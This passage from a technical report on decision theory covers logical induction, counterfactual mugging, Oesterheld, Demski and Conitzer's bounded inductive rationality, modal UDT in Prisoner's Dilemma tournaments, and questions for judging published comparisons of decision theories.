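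This makes it possible to calculate the value of paying in the logical version of counterfactual mugging. Before the algorithm has worked out the digit, it gives odd and even a probability of about 1/2 each, so paying is worth $4,950. After it has worked out that the digit is even, paying is worth −$100. An updateful agent and an updateless agent can use the same algorithm, the first with its latest probabilities and the second with those from an earlier day. On that earlier day, the agent can also condition on the false statement "the digit is odd", whereas in a proof-based agent a false statement implies everything.

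But someone still has to choose the day. Going back to an earlier day is also less straightforward than going back to a Bayesian prior. A Bayesian agent's present beliefs are her prior conditioned on what she has seen, so her prior already covers every observation she might make. The later probabilities of a logical inductor, as this kind of algorithm is called, aren't its early ones conditioned on what it has seen since.

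This example shows what an agent loses by using only its latest probabilities. The agent knows a secret bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, that a powerful predictor doesn't know. It takes either a $5 or a $10 note. If the bit is 1, it also gets $100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 note had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 note on 0 and the $10 note on 1, which averages 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50. An agent that always acts on its knowledge of the bit learns to take the $10 note every time, and averages $10. When the bit is 0, it gains nothing from the prediction, and when the bit is 1, it can't change what it would have done on 0. Poker players face the same problem when they play a strong hand quietly so that quiet play doesn't always reveal a weak one.

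Logical induction doesn't get rid of spurious reasoning either. In the original choice between a $5 and a $10 note, a trader with most of the money in the market can keep betting that the $10 note would be worthless if the agent took it. The market cancels these bets when the agent takes the $5 note, so the trader never loses money and the agent never learns that the bets were wrong. The probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action whose probability falls below a small threshold. The agent then learns to take the $10 note almost every time, but it occasionally takes a bad action on purpose.

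That remedy fails if the payoff also depends on a prediction. Suppose the agent gets its note plus $100 multiplied by the algorithm's own probability that the agent takes the $5 note. An agent that reliably took the $5 note would get about $105. But the algorithm doesn't know in advance when the agent will experiment, so its prediction is the same whichever note the agent takes in its experiments. The agent learns that the $10 note is always worth $5 more, so it takes that note and ends up with about $10.

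Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid assigning values to actions the agent doesn't take. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. It has to meet two conditions:

- Its own estimates of its rewards must not be too high on average in the long run.
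- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what it promised.

In a series of bets on unpredictable binary digits of pi, such an agent learns to bet on the digit when the safe alternative pays less than 1/2, and to take the alternative when it pays more. It can also handle an offer that a logically omniscient agent cannot. The safe option pays 1/2, and the risky option pays 1 if the agent's program takes the safe option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would know which one it was going to take, and would then prefer the other. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns that it gets 0 whenever it takes the risky option, so it settles on the safe one.

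The theory's answer to counterfactual mugging still depends on what the tester counts as an option. If the agent chooses only after seeing tails, refusing guarantees no loss, so it learns to refuse. If it chooses a policy before each toss, paying averages $4,950. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agent learns to get at least the average payoff of an option with random payoffs, so in this case it learns to pay.

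### Several agents

A basic decision problem includes only one agent. To add others, we give each agent its own action sentences and let its rule mention the others' actions only inside boxes. The agents' equations then have a unique joint solution. Barasz and colleagues did this for the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *A primer on provability logic*, Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a program that computes what two such agents do against each other, and it was fast enough to check the examples in the paper. Fallenstein posted an implementation of modal UDT in February 2015.

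Two further calculations, again this report's own, show how modal UDT does in such a tournament. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent does. If we rename "cooperate" as "take one box" and "FairBot cooperates" as "box B is full", a game against FairBot becomes Newcomb's problem with P ↔ □A. So if modal UDT uses PA and tests cooperation first, it takes its default action, and FairBot defects. Modal UDT then gets 1 if its default is to defect and 0 if its default is to cooperate. PrudentBot gets 2 against FairBot.

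Now suppose two modal UDT agents play each other. Exact copies cooperate, but let one agent test cooperating first and the other test defecting first:

| Level | Tests cooperating first | Tests defecting first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defects |
| 1 | defects | defects |
| 2 | defects | cooperates |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 4 and above | default | default |

All four combinations of actions occur in levels 0 to 3, so PA can't rule any of them out. Neither agent can then prove that an action leads to any particular outcome, so both take their default actions. If each agent's default is the action it tests first, one cooperates and gets 0, and the other defects and gets 3. Their cooperation has ended because they test actions in different orders, which nobody would regard as part of the theory.

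Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski hopes this will make it easier to show when an agent can trust its successors, since the theorem is an obstacle to this for agents that rely on proofs. But FairBot cooperates with itself because of Löb's theorem, so probabilistic agents would need a different way to achieve cooperation.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that two of their learning agents can converge to any pattern of play that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that includes mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A single match between two such agents is therefore weak evidence for or against their theory, because the theory also allows other results.

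### Judging a published comparison

A reader who wants to know whether a published comparison is fair can ask:

1. Did every theory face the same problem, including the same order of events?
2. Did every theory receive the same inputs, such as the prior, the observations and the intermediate events?
3. Did the agents have the same axioms and search limits, and did the tester fix them before choosing the problem?
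4. Does the prediction depend on the agent's action, on a proof about it, or on a simulation, and how much can the predictor calculate?
5. Would the result change if the agents tested their actions in a different order or had different defaults?
6. Did the tester score acts, policies or whole theories, and at what point in the story?

Aryal and colleagues report that their infra-Bayesian agent finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and does better than classical decision theory agents. But EDT also takes one box, so a classical agent that conditions on its own action should do equally well if it has the same information. The infra-Bayesian agent has a model of the type of environment it is in. If its rivals' models leave out the fact that the prediction depends on the agent's policy, its better performance is evidence for including that fact, and only weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism.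 Their other test scores agents by worst-case regret, which is how far they fall short of the best policy in the least favourable environment. That favours an agent designed to maximize its worst-case expected value.
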